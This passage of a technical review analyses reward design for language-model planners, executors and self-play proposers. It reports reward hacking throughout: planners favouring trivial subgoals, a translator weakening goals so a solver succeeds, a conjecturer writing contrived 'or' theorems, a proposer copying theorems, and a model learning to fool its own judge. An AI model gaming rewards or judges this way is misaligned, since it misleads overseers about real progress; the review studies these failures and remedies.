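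The same problem arises when a reward adds up tests or reasoning steps. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, warns that rewarding the number of passed tests can lead a model to prolong its runs just to pass more of them. Its default run still used that reward, without a length penalty. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports an actual failure in models that solve problems step by step. A separate reward model scored each step and gave "thinking" steps particularly high scores. When training added up the scores, the model produced more thinking steps and fewer that worked towards a solution.

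*Stop Summation* proposes using the minimum score instead of the sum. For subgoals, this would no longer reward a planner for adding more of them, but it would still reward choosing easy ones. A plan of ten file listings would still pass every check about 90 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the patch.

### How far real training meets the premises

Few planners earn reward for executor success alone. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (2024) describes the usual hierarchical methods that preceded language-model agents as ones in which the planner's reward comes from the environment and only the executor earns reward for approaching the subgoal. The planner still has to learn what the executor can do. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) therefore tests a fraction of the proposed subgoals by running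 the executor's current policy without exploration noise, and the planner learns from the outcomes which subgoals are out of reach. The planner's objective is still to reach the final goal by a short path, so an achievable subgoal in the wrong direction has no value.

Moonshot rewards its planner for executor success, measured as the rate at which subagents finish their subtasks. According to *Kimi K2.5*, this reward is meant to prevent "spurious parallelism", in which the planner launches many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The reward should discourage subtasks that subagents cannot finish, but it does nothing against trivial ones, because subagents finish those almost every time.

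Moonshot also limits the number of steps, counting only the longest-running subagent in each parallel stage. Zhang's survey describes this limit as a penalty on pseudo-parallelism. The penalty is incomplete, because a trivial subagent that runs alongside a longer one adds nothing to the count. Moonshot's better protection is to reduce the weight on the finish rate to zero during training. In the worked example, this would lower *a* past both thresholds, making the patch the best choice. *Kimi K2.5* reports that accuracy rose smoothly during training, but Zhang points out that the public material is not detailed enough to reproduce the training. The effect of the finish rate on its own is therefore unknown.

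How difficult a subgoal is depends on the executor. A very capable executor would succeed at nearly everything, so the reward would be almost the same for every subgoal. With a weaker one, the planner may learn quirks specific to that model. Si and colleagues use both a strong and a weak executor because they worry that a single one would teach the planner false patterns.

A language-model planner can propose trivial subgoals from the start, so it doesn't need to discover them during training. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) tested Qwen-2.5 14B as a planner, before any reinforcement learning, on 20 tasks in small grid worlds. The model wrote an average of 8 subgoals per plan, compared with about 3.6 in hand-written plans, and 5.3 of the 8 had no counterpart in the hand-written plan. The comparison relied on shared words, so it probably counted some useful subgoals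 as extra because the model had phrased them differently. But many of the unmatched subgoals were small movements such as "Turn left to face the wall".

The premise that nothing else ties the subgoal to the task fails more often than the others, though the ties vary in strength. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a planner whose written reasoning guides a frozen executor. Half of the reward is the executor's final success. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the executor's success rate. In the worked example, this increase would be 0 for listing the files, 0.175 for reproducing the bug and 0.21 for the patch, which is the right order. On code benchmarks, planners trained this way did 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points better across three models than planners trained on final success alone. The two training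 methods differed in both the quality score and the measured increase, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ties the planner's reward more loosely to executor success. The model divides a mathematical problem into several alternative sets of subproblems and uses each set in eight attempts at the original problem. If any set leads to a correct answer, each set must produce at least one to earn its reward. A useless set that left the success rate at 0.20 per attempt would pass this test 83 percent of the time, and a set that raised the rate to 0.41 would pass about 99 percent of the time. The better set would still earn more on average, but it would pass only about a fifth more often despite roughly doubling the success rate.

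*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) gives no reward for delegation when the whole task fails. When the task succeeds, each delegation earns a reward equal to its share of the "leaves", the subtasks that no agent divided further. A planner therefore can't gain reward from trivial subtasks in a failed run, but it can in a successful one. For example, a delegation responsible for two of four leaves earns 0.5. If it led to six additional trivial leaves, it would be responsible for eight of ten and earn 0.8.

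### A planner that writes the goal it is judged on

All four premises nearly hold in one experiment in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026). A language model reads a planning task in ordinary English and translates it into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A conventional search program, which is the executor here, then looks for a plan that reaches the goal in the translation. If the model is rewarded only when the search succeeds, it can get more reward by writing an easier goal. For example, if a task requires a red block on a blue one and the blue block on a green one, the model could leave out the second condition.

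Without training, Qwen2.5-7B produced translations that the program could solve in 34.8 percent of tasks, and that were both solvable and faithful to the original in 27.1 percent. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the program's success, the solvable share rose to 39.8 percent, while the share that was also faithful fell slightly to 25.6 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the untrained model could call the search program up to six times per task.

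The fall of 1.5 points could easily be chance. There was a clearer rise in the share of solved translations that misrepresented the task, from 22.1 to 35.7 percent. Weakened goals were the most common type of misrepresentation after training, at 38.4 percent, so roughly one in seven solved translations had a goal easier than the original task's.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same model two more roles, a Judge that predicts whether the search will succeed and an Editor that repairs failed translations. With these roles, the system solved 66.3 percent of tasks faithfully, and only 6.4 percent of the solved translations misrepresented the task. It is not obvious why this worked, because the Judge's training data recorded whether the search succeeded but not whether the translation was faithful. The results for the system without a Judge are also inconsistent. On block-stacking tasks with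 disguised names, its success rate is 0 percent in one set of results, but its faithful success rate is 13 percent in another. The evidence that the simple reward encourages easier goals is therefore stronger than the evidence for this remedy.

### Training against a frozen learned executor

Zenkner and colleagues' method, Solver-Aware Decomposition, rewards the planner when the executor can recover a reference program. They tested it on three families of programming tasks. Deepcoder tasks transform lists of whole numbers with operations such as Map, Filter and Sort. Lambdabeam tasks add a conditional and let the executor build its own small functions. Robustfill tasks transform strings. Each task withholds one input-output example from the models to test whether the finished program generalizes.

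The planner and executor are transformers with three layers each. The executor learned to write the next piece of a reference program from the current inputs and the final target outputs before Zenkner and colleagues froze it. When paired with the planner, it receives the proposed subgoal instead of the final target.

The planner's reward for a subgoal g is

R(g) = −CE(executor's prediction from the current inputs and g, q*)

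where q* is the next piece of the reference program. CE is the cross-entropy, which is zero if the executor gives q* a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. The formula doesn't contain the reference subgoal, so a proposal can differ from it completely and still earn a high reward if it leads the executor to write q*.

An imitation loss supplies the missing pressure towards reference subgoals. The full training objective, which the software minimizes, is

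L = −log πₚ(g* | x, s) − E[A × log πₚ(g | x, s)] − 0.01 × H

The first term is the imitation loss, which falls as the planner gives the reference subgoal g* a higher probability. In the second term, A is the advantage of a sampled subgoal over the planner's most probable one, and E is the average over samples. H is the entropy of the planner's choices, a measure of their variety, so the last term discourages the planner from always proposing the same subgoal.

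#### Without the imitation loss

When Zenkner and colleagues removed the imitation loss, the planner matched the reference subgoal in only 2 to 9 percent of training steps, compared with 75 to 80 percent with the loss. The executor still improved, eventually writing the correct next piece in 58 to 60 percent of steps on Deepcoder and 53 to 54 percent on Lambdabeam, but the system solved fewer than 20 percent of new tasks. Zenkner and colleagues conclude that the planner had found degenerate subgoals that let the executor recover part of the programs in training but did not transfer.

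Part of the fall occurs because the training figures measure single steps, while the test figure measures whole programs. At 59 percent per step, the executor would complete a four-step program correctly about 12 percent of the time. The whole-program result also comes from a single training run.

It is also doubtful that the reward favoured these subgoals. With the imitation loss, the executor was correct in 70 to 73 percent of training steps on Deepcoder and 65 to 67 percent on Lambdabeam, so the better planner also led to higher executor accuracy. Accuracy is not identical to the reward, but the two should be closely related. The collapse therefore looks more like a poor local optimum than a successful exploitation of the reward. The small planner had no pretraining to suggest sensible subgoals, and feedback from the executor was apparently not enough for it to find them.

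An imitation loss can also help when the reward really does favour a useless subgoal. Return to the worked example, and suppose that the planner chooses only between listing the files and reproducing the bug, with the second as the reference subgoal. Let q be the probability of reproducing the bug and w the weight on imitation. The planner then maximizes

0.99(1 − q) + 0.70q + w × ln q

The best probability q of reproducing the bug is w / 0.29, up to a maximum of 1, where w is the weight on imitation. With w = 0.1, the planner reproduces the bug only 34 percent of the time, and with w of 0.29 or more it always does. The remedy therefore depends on enough weight on imitation and on good reference subgoals. If the patch were also available, a strong imitation loss would still make the planner reproduce the bug, even though the patch gives a slightly higher chance of final success.

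#### With the imitation loss

Executor feedback was useful once the imitation loss kept the planner near sensible subgoals. The table gives test results in percent, averaged over five training runs. The two rows in each pair use the same executor.

| Tasks | Planner trained on | Subgoal matches reference | Executor writes reference piece | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | imitation only | 79.2 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
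| Deepcoder | imitation and executor feedback | 31.7 | 87.2 | 73.6 |
| Lambdabeam | imitation only | 69.9 | 54.2 | 58.5 |
| Lambdabeam | imitation and executor feedback | 33.7 | 61.9 | 64.9 |

The planner with executor feedback agreed with the reference much less often, but the agent solved more tasks. These test figures differ considerably from the training figures above for the same method, so it is safer to compare figures only within each set.

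A planner trained by imitation alone can propose a subgoal that resembles the reference but can't be reached. In the earlier task that starts from the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1, such a planner proposed 7, 0, 2, 3, −1. This matches the reference subgoal, 7, −1, 2, −2, −1, in three of five places, so its loss is small. But no single operation can produce it, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers, 0 and −1. Executor feedback gives such a subgoal a low reward however closely it resembles the reference.

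The advantage also appeared on programs longer than those in training. On five-step programs, the share of tasks solved rose from 33.3 to 40.7 percent on Deepcoder and from 28.5 to 32.5 percent on Lambdabeam. On 129 list tasks from a separate study of human learning, the share rose from 33.0 to 42.3 percent without further training.

When Zenkner and colleagues gave the executor the reference subgoals directly, it solved 94.7 percent of the ordinary Deepcoder tasks, far more than with the trained planner. However, out of 2,000 Deepcoder tasks, the executor solved an average of 63 with the trained planner's subgoals that it failed with the reference subgoals. Fewer than 2 percent of those solutions matched the reference program. A subgoal that agrees poorly with the reference is therefore not necessarily degenerate.

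The figures also fit a less favourable explanation, that the planner often just passes on the final target. The executor learned to write each piece from that target, so this is the kind of input it saw in training. A planner that always did this would match the reference at the last step of every program and almost nowhere else, which comes to 20 percent on five-step programs. The actual agreement on those programs was 21.5 percent on Deepcoder and 21.4 percent on Lambdabeam. This may be a coincidence, and in some of the printed examples the planner does write real intermediate subgoals. But if it often passes on the final target, part of its advantage comes from avoiding bad subgoals rather than finding better ones.

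Robustfill served as a control because each step must produce the next part of the output string, so the planner cannot choose the order of the work. Zenkner and colleagues predicted that executor feedback would make no difference, and the agent solved 94.1 percent of tasks with or without it. This suggests that the improvement on lists came from the choice of subgoals rather than from a general benefit of the extra training term.

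Another experiment applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, with separate added weights for the planner and the executor. After initial training on Deepcoder, the pair solved 56 of 200 tasks. From there, 250 more steps of imitation alone raised the total to 61, while 250 steps of imitation combined with executor feedback raised it to 69. The version trained with feedback solved 13 tasks that the other did not and failed on 5 that the other solved. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Both versions kept the imitation loss, so the experiment did not test whether the collapse seen in small transformers also occurs in this model. Neither planner could earn reward just by setting an easy goal, because the executor still had to recover the reference program.

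## Why rewarding difficulty produces contrived subgoals

If rewarding success leads a planner to propose easy subgoals, an obvious fix is to reward difficulty instead, giving the highest reward for subgoals the executor achieves only some of the time. Most of the evidence on this fix comes from self-play, where a proposer writes practice problems for a solver rather than steps in a plan. A practice problem helps by changing the solver's weights so that the solver does better on later problems, while a subgoal helps by changing the state of the current task. In both settings, a reward that depends only on the success rate is the same for any two equally difficult proposals, however much they differ in usefulness.

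Suppose the planner for the Django bug earns 1 − p(g) for any subgoal g that the executor has a nonzero probability p(g) of completing. Writing a test that reproduces the bug, which the executor manages 60 percent of the time, earns 0.40. Creating an empty notes file always succeeds, so it now earns nothing, and the planner no longer gains from trivial subgoals. But a subgoal that does nothing to fix the bug, such as "rewrite the email module without any loops", which the executor might manage one time in eight, earns 0.875.

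### Asymmetric self-play

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, which they called Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing it, for example by walking through a maze and opening a door. Bob must then either repeat the task from the same starting point or undo it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

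- γ × max(0, t_B − t_A) for Alice
- −γ × t_B for Bob

where γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps that remained in the episode. With 80 steps per episode, a 5-step task that Bob fails earns Alice 70γ and a 20-step task that Bob fails earns 40γ. Alice therefore does best with the shortest tasks that are still beyond Bob. Impossible tasks are not a problem, because Alice has just done the task and the undoing version runs only in environments where actions are nearly reversible.

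Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that in a small, deterministic world, this training can settle only when Bob takes the shortest route between any two states. If Alice still earned reward on some task, Bob would be taking longer than necessary and could improve. If Bob were slow on a task Alice never set, she could earn reward by setting it. Once Bob can do every task, he can also do the target task, so it doesn't matter which tasks Alice chose along the way. A language model cannot master every possible theorem or program, so the choice of practice problems matters a great deal.

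The content of Bob's practice tasks already affected learning in the mazes before training had converged. In one target task, the agent started in the dark and had to turn on a light before it could find its way. Self-play sped up learning considerably when the practice tasks usually involved turning the light on, but much less when they taught Bob to leave it off.

*Learning with AMIGo* (2020) rewards the proposer more explicitly for goals that are hard but achievable. The proposer earns a positive reward if the solver takes more than a threshold number of steps to reach the goal, and a negative reward if the solver reaches it sooner or not at all. The threshold rises as the solver improves.

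### Self-Guided Self-Play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* tests difficulty rewards over unusually long training runs. Its method, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical theorems written in the proof-checking language Lean. Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model act as Conjecturer, Solver and Guide. Each round has four steps:

1. For every theorem that the Solver has not yet proved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related theorem that should help to prove it.
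2. The Solver attempts each original and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the original and the clarity of its wording.
4. Training updates the Solver on its correct proofs of theorems that it proves at most half the time, and updates the Conjecturer on the reward below.

The Conjecturer's reward is a difficulty term multiplied by the Guide's score. If s is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, the difficulty term is

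- 0 if s = 0, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent in the round
- 1 − s otherwise

A theorem that the Solver proves in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875 before the Guide's score is applied, and one that it proves in four of eight gets 0.5. This initial reward is the same for a useful lemma and a contrived statement if the Solver proves them equally often.

#### What the Conjecturer wrote without the Guide

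When training used only the difficulty term, the Conjecturer's theorems eventually became long and convoluted. Over 80 percent came to have an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10 percent of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. The Solver could prove more of these theorems than of those written under the Guide, so it had more to train on, but it solved fewer of the original problems.

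One published example involves a theorem about the side lengths of a triangle. After 195 rounds with the Guide, the Conjecturer produced a version that assumes an order for the lengths, a case needed in a proof of the original. Without the Guide, it produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

A plausible reason why "or" earns the Conjecturer such high rewards is that the Solver has to guess which alternative to prove. To prove "A or B", the Solver needs to prove only one of the two. If a conclusion joins eight alternatives, of which only one is provable, and the Solver picks one at random, it succeeds one time in eight and the Conjecturer earns a reward of 0.875. Practice at guessing does not help with the original theorem.

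#### How much the Guide helped

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* compares methods by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of theorems solved as the number of attempts grows, then using the curve to project a ceiling for that share. The projected ceiling was 7 percent higher with the Guide than with plain reinforcement learning, which trains the Solver only on the original theorems. Other versions changed the Conjecturer's input or training.

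| Version | Sees the unsolved theorem | Conjecturer's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | difficulty × Guide's score | ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | yes | difficulty | ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen Conjecturer | yes | none | below "no Guide", above plain reinforcement learning |
| No target | no | difficulty | no better than plain reinforcement learning |

The Guide's own contribution is small, a difference of 1.6 points or about 53 theorems. Fitting to random halves of the data moved the projected ceiling by about 1.1 percent, and that error leaves out variation between training runs. The full method's lead at every point in training is better evidence for the Guide.

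Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved theorem as a target seems to have mattered more than the Guide. The version without the Guide and the version without a target used the same difficulty reward, but only the one with a target improved on plain reinforcement learning. Without a target, the Conjecturer still wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but they were useless for proving the original theorems.

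A frozen Conjecturer cannot learn to exploit its reward, but the Solver soon learned most of what it could from the Conjecturer's problems, and suitable ones ran out. Training the Conjecturer on the hackable difficulty reward still gave better results than freezing it. The contrived theorems became common only after about four million attempts, so a shorter experiment could easily have missed them.

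The difficulty reward also depends on some variety in the Solver's behaviour. With a different training method, the Solver became almost deterministic and proved most theorems either every time or never. The Conjecturer received no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than the same Solver training without a Conjecturer. A planner rewarded in this way would also have nothing to learn from if its executor always succeeded or always failed at a given subgoal.

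### Could the Conjecturer learn to game the Guide?

The Guide follows a written rubric. It rates relevance from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4 and redundant assumptions as 0 or 1, and its score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. Any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero automatically, and the rubric gives several unrelated "or" clauses as an example of such complexity. The researchers arrived at this rubric by reading generated problems during a long test run and adding penalties for the flaws they noticed. The low share of "or" conclusions under the Guide is therefore weak evidence that the Guide recognizes useful problems, because the rubric penalizes that flaw by name.

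The formula can also reward irrelevant problems. A theorem unrelated to the target gets 1 for relevance, but still scores 4 overall if it has a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions. If the Solver proves it once in eight attempts, the Conjecturer earns 0.875 × 4 = 3.5. A clean, directly useful lemma scores 7, but earns the same reward if the Solver proves it four times in eight (0.5 × 7 = 3.5). So the Conjecturer can make up for irrelevance with difficulty even if the Guide makes no mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* does not report that this happened.

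The Guide's average score stayed high throughout training, but it would also have stayed high if the Conjecturer had learned to write poor problems that the Guide scored highly. The Solver trained on more of a target's related problems as it came closer to solving that target, which is more encouraging. But this could also be due to general improvement in the Solver, which would let it prove more problems of every kind.

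In another setting, a model learned to fool a judge quite quickly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. In one run, a panel of three models from different companies still passed 55 percent of the wrong answers, even though it accepted an answer only if all three agreed.

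Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it got about 84 percent of answers right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points. The Guide also has a narrower job than Zhou's judge, because Lean checks the proofs and the Conjecturer can mislead the Guide only about relevance and clarity. But relevance is harder to check than a numerical answer. Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess. This cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72 to 1 percent, but the Guide has no single correct lemma to commit to.

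A more direct check would give the Solver the lemma and measure whether it proves the target more often, as in the removal tests for subgoals. This would take a lot of compute, and it would be uninformative for targets so hard that the Solver fails even with a good lemma. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* acknowledges that a frozen Guide is probably not enough for the hardest problems, and suggests training it on data about which practice problems were soon followed by a solution to their target.

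### Rewarding what the solver learns

Another approach rewards the proposer for the solver's progress instead of for difficulty. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* trains the solver on the proposed problems and rewards the proposer for any improvement on a separate set of hard problems. This measures progress almost directly, but each reward requires extra training runs.

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses gradients to estimate the improvement with less compute. A gradient describes how the solver's weights should change to make a given solution more probable. If the gradients for a practice problem and a reference problem point in similar directions, a small training step on the first should also help with the second. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

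In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote and solved programming problems. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The table gives average accuracy late in training, in percent.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| none (only the solver trains) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The difficulty reward helped on coding, which resembled the practice problems, but not on mathematics, which did not resemble them. The first row comes from a single run and the others from three runs each, so the differences of two or three points on mathematics are only suggestive.

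*CompassPlay* then used the same 3,323 Lean theorems but showed the proposer one that the solver had already proved, and used the gradient for that proof as the reference. After 75 rounds, 96 percent of the proposer's eligible theorems were near-copies of the one in its prompt, and an earlier check found that most were the same theorem with different names. A copy has almost the same gradient as the original, so it earns nearly the maximum reward, but the solver learns very little from it. In the terms used for subgoals, the proposals went from irrelevant to redundant.

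Multiplying the reward by a measure of how many words differed from the original kept copying below 0.5 percent. With this correction, the solver proved 2,031 theorems in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward alone. *CompassPlay* emphasizes that its method reached 2,010 with 40 percent less computing time. But the solver gained only 21 theorems in the last 57 rounds, and when progress is that slow, a small lead in theorems looks like a large lead in time. Each method also had only one run.

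*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) likewise reports that, for optimization problems, rewarding a problem's structure gives better results than rewarding its solve rate. The method regularly updates the preferred structure, using problems that are moderately difficult for the current solver.

### Filtering problems before training

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of reward matters less than which problems enter training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and predict their output. The proposer, which wrote the programs, earned 1 minus the accuracy of the solver, which predicted the output. A data gate admitted a program only if it ran without error and produced the same output twice.

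Pu and colleagues also varied the solver's reward and the proposer's difficulty score. The solver earned reward either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. In the second case, if 12 of 16 attempts give the same answer, each of the 12 earns 0.75 whether or not the answer is right. The proposer's difficulty score used either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. A second set of runs used a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The figures are accuracy on test problems.

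| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| true output | true output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| true output | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| own claim | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| true output | true output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| own claim | true output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| true output | agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
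| own claim | agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate improved and every run without it collapsed. When the solver's reward depended on the true output, the collapse came from ambiguous programs, whose output varied with details such as the order in which Python lists a set. A solver cannot reliably predict this output, so the programs count as very difficult and earn the proposer a high reward. The artificial language did not allow such programs, and the same rewards did no harm there even without a gate. When the solver's reward depended on agreement, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and accuracy fell in both languages.

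In the "Grounded Proposer Paradox," a solver rewarded for agreement and trained without the gate collapsed faster in Python when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that a proposer with access to true outputs writes clean, well-formed programs, on which the solver more easily reaches a false consensus. Two of their other results make this explanation doubtful. When the solver's reward depended on true outputs, the training data filled with ambiguous programs, even though the proposer's reward was the same. In the artificial language, accuracy ended higher when the proposer's reward used true outputs (0.38) than when it used the proposer's claims (0.18).

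#### How leaky a gate can be

Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected, scoring the solver by agreement and difficulty by the proposer's own claims. With a leak of 5 percent, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. It was still 0.65 at a leak of 20 percent but fell to 0.004 at 40 percent. On a broader set of tests, accuracy at a leak of 40 percent was 0.33, about half the 0.62 reached with a strict gate but slightly above the 0.31 measured before training. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a collapse on the task the model trained for.

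The exact threshold is uncertain. A leak of 5 percent from the start left test accuracy at 0.67. In another run, Pu and colleagues introduced the same leak after 150 steps with a strict gate. Accuracy at step 450 was 0.42, compared with 0.67 in a run that kept the strict gate throughout. The theory doesn't explain why a later leak would do more damage, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

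The gate ensures that a problem has a definite answer, but the problem may still not be worth solving. In Self-Guided Self-Play, Lean already provided much of the same assurance, because the Conjecturer earned reward only for theorems with a checked proof, yet contrived theorems still passed. A planner could use a similar gate to discard subgoals with no reliable completion check. This would remove ungrounded and ambiguous subgoals, but it would keep the subgoal of removing loops from the email module if a script could confirm that the loops were gone and the tests still passed.

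### A theory of diverse conjectures

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, propose making the practice problems more diverse. They represent all theorems as points in a graph and connect two theorems if every prover of a given type succeeds on them at similar rates. A conjecturer starts from theorems with known proofs and follows the connections to new ones.

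Their first result needs five assumptions:

- Training starts from a set of theorems with known proofs.
- A prover trained on theorems with known proofs succeeds reliably on nearly all theorems of that kind.
- Success rates differ little between neighbouring theorems.
- The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite and well connected, so that any finite group of theorems has many lines leading out of it.

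Under these assumptions, even a conjecturer that moves at random makes the number of provable theorems grow exponentially. The last assumption rules out the failure in which the conjecturer stays inside a cluster of similar theorems, such as ever longer arithmetic problems. To study that failure, Chen and Li drop the assumption and count the theorems within τ steps of a theorem the prover can already prove. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems lie in different clusters can reach more new ones.

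Their diversity measure estimates this reach from the training problems. Start at a random training problem, take τ random steps, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. Then

diversity = 1 / Σ (q(x)² / π(x))

where the sum runs over all theorems and π(x) is the share of time that an endless random walk would spend at x. If there are 100 theorems with equal π and the walk ends evenly spread over 10 of them, the diversity is 0.1. If it ends evenly spread over all 100, the diversity is 1. Chen and Li prove that high diversity guarantees a large reach, provided the prover succeeds on most of its training problems.

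The improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximize this measure, which favours links that lead out of the current cluster. The proof that it explores faster covers only a special class of graphs made of equal, fully connected clusters. With 1,000 theorems per cluster and 5 neighbouring clusters, a random step leaves the cluster about 0.5 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for a step by the improved conjecturer. The work is entirely theoretical and assumes a list of neighbours with similar success rates, which a language model that writes conjectures does not supply.

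Diverse subgoals can also be irrelevant. The graph contains every true statement, including contrived ones with long chains of "or", and the measure doesn't account for whether anyone wants to prove a theorem. A planner rewarded for diversity would have less reason to request the same test twice, but it could still request irrelevant changes, such as type annotations in the email module, a loop-free rewrite of it, and a translation of its comments into French.

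## When planner and executor stop dividing the work

A planner and an executor can fail even when every subgoal is useful, if they stop dividing the work. At one extreme, each subgoal is a single action, so the planner makes every decision. For the Django bug, it would tell the executor to open a file, then go to line 40, then delete a word. At the other extreme, the only subgoal is "fix the bug", which leaves every decision to the executor. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, point out that either extreme amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with one policy. The agent may still solve tasks, so final success doesn't rule out the problem.

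### Options that shrink or never end

Researchers first studied these limits in options, which are reusable sub-policies. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination function β(s), which gives the probability that it stops in state s. Johnson and Weitzenfeld give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with one option per room. The kitchen option starts at the kitchen door, cleans the kitchen and stops at the door to the next room. A higher-level policy, which corresponds to the planner, picks a new option whenever one stops.

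Option-critic, a method from 2017, lets every option start in any state and learns the policies and termination functions from the task reward, so no designer has to define the options. But its options tend to shrink until each lasts a single step. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical learning, also describes the opposite result, in which one option runs through every episode. Another overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), says the options shrink because single actions are always enough for an optimal policy. The task reward therefore gives no incentive to keep options long.

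The rule that trains the termination function adds a push in one direction. It uses the option advantage

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)

where Q(s, o) is the estimated future reward from running option o in state s, and the maximum is over all options. Training raises β(s) when A is negative and would lower it if A were positive. But A is never positive, because the maximum includes o itself. Suppose the robot is running the kitchen option, worth 0.60, when the hallway option is worth 0.62. Then A = −0.02 and the kitchen option becomes more likely to stop. If the robot later learns that the kitchen option was better all along, A rises to 0 and the stopping probability stays where it is. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, note that another option often looks better during learning simply because the value estimates are noisy.

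In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) analyse the rule this training leads towards: continue only if the current option is worth more than the best one available. If the same estimates also determine which option the agent picks, this condition is never met, and the agent stops at every step. If the agent sometimes picks options to explore, the rule can block that exploration. In one constructed example, the total reward lost through bad choices is at least (T − 2)/64 after T steps, whereas stopping at every step limits the loss to about 64 ln T. This is a worst case, and with those constants the first bound exceeds the second only after about 44,000 steps. They also give an example where the rule does better than stopping at every step.

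Liu and Jing's experiments show that a hierarchy's success can be misleading. In a small four-room maze, going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps to the goal from about 960 to 117. When every option had to stop after one step, the same increase cut it from about 960 to 123. The extra options therefore helped almost as much when they could not divide the task into longer pieces.

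The extra options helped because where one was wrong, another could be right. In one version of the maze, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59 percent of cells, and this share did not fall as Liu and Jing added options. But the share of cells in which every option was wrong fell from 59 to 4 percent. When the options explored more during training, a single option reached the goal in about 37 steps. A language-model planner that does better with more subagents could likewise be benefiting from several chances at the same problem rather than from a good division of it.

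#### Remedies

*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) introduces a deliberation cost, a penalty for every switch between options. It adds a constant c to A in the termination rule. Setting c = 0.05 raises the kitchen option's A from −0.02 to +0.03, so that option becomes less likely to stop. It also raises the best option's A to +0.05, so training makes that option ever less likely to stop too. Too large a penalty therefore pushes the agent towards the other limit, where one option runs for the whole task. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that the method is very sensitive to the size of the penalty.

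Their own method, the Termination Critic, uses the task reward to train the policies inside the options but not the termination function. It trains the termination function to make each option's final state predictable, by minimizing the entropy of the final states, a measure of how spread out they are. An option that ends in any of four states with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0. The entropy is calculated across all the states from which the option starts, so an option that always stopped after one step would score badly. It would end close to wherever it began, and its final states would be widely spread.

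The objective does not depend on which final state an option reaches, so a predictable dead end scores as well as a doorway. In practice, the algorithm tends to choose states that the agent visits often. Harutyunyan and colleagues also note that the objective has a trivial solution in which an option never stops. Their algorithm did not arrive at this solution, but they had no general way to rule it out.

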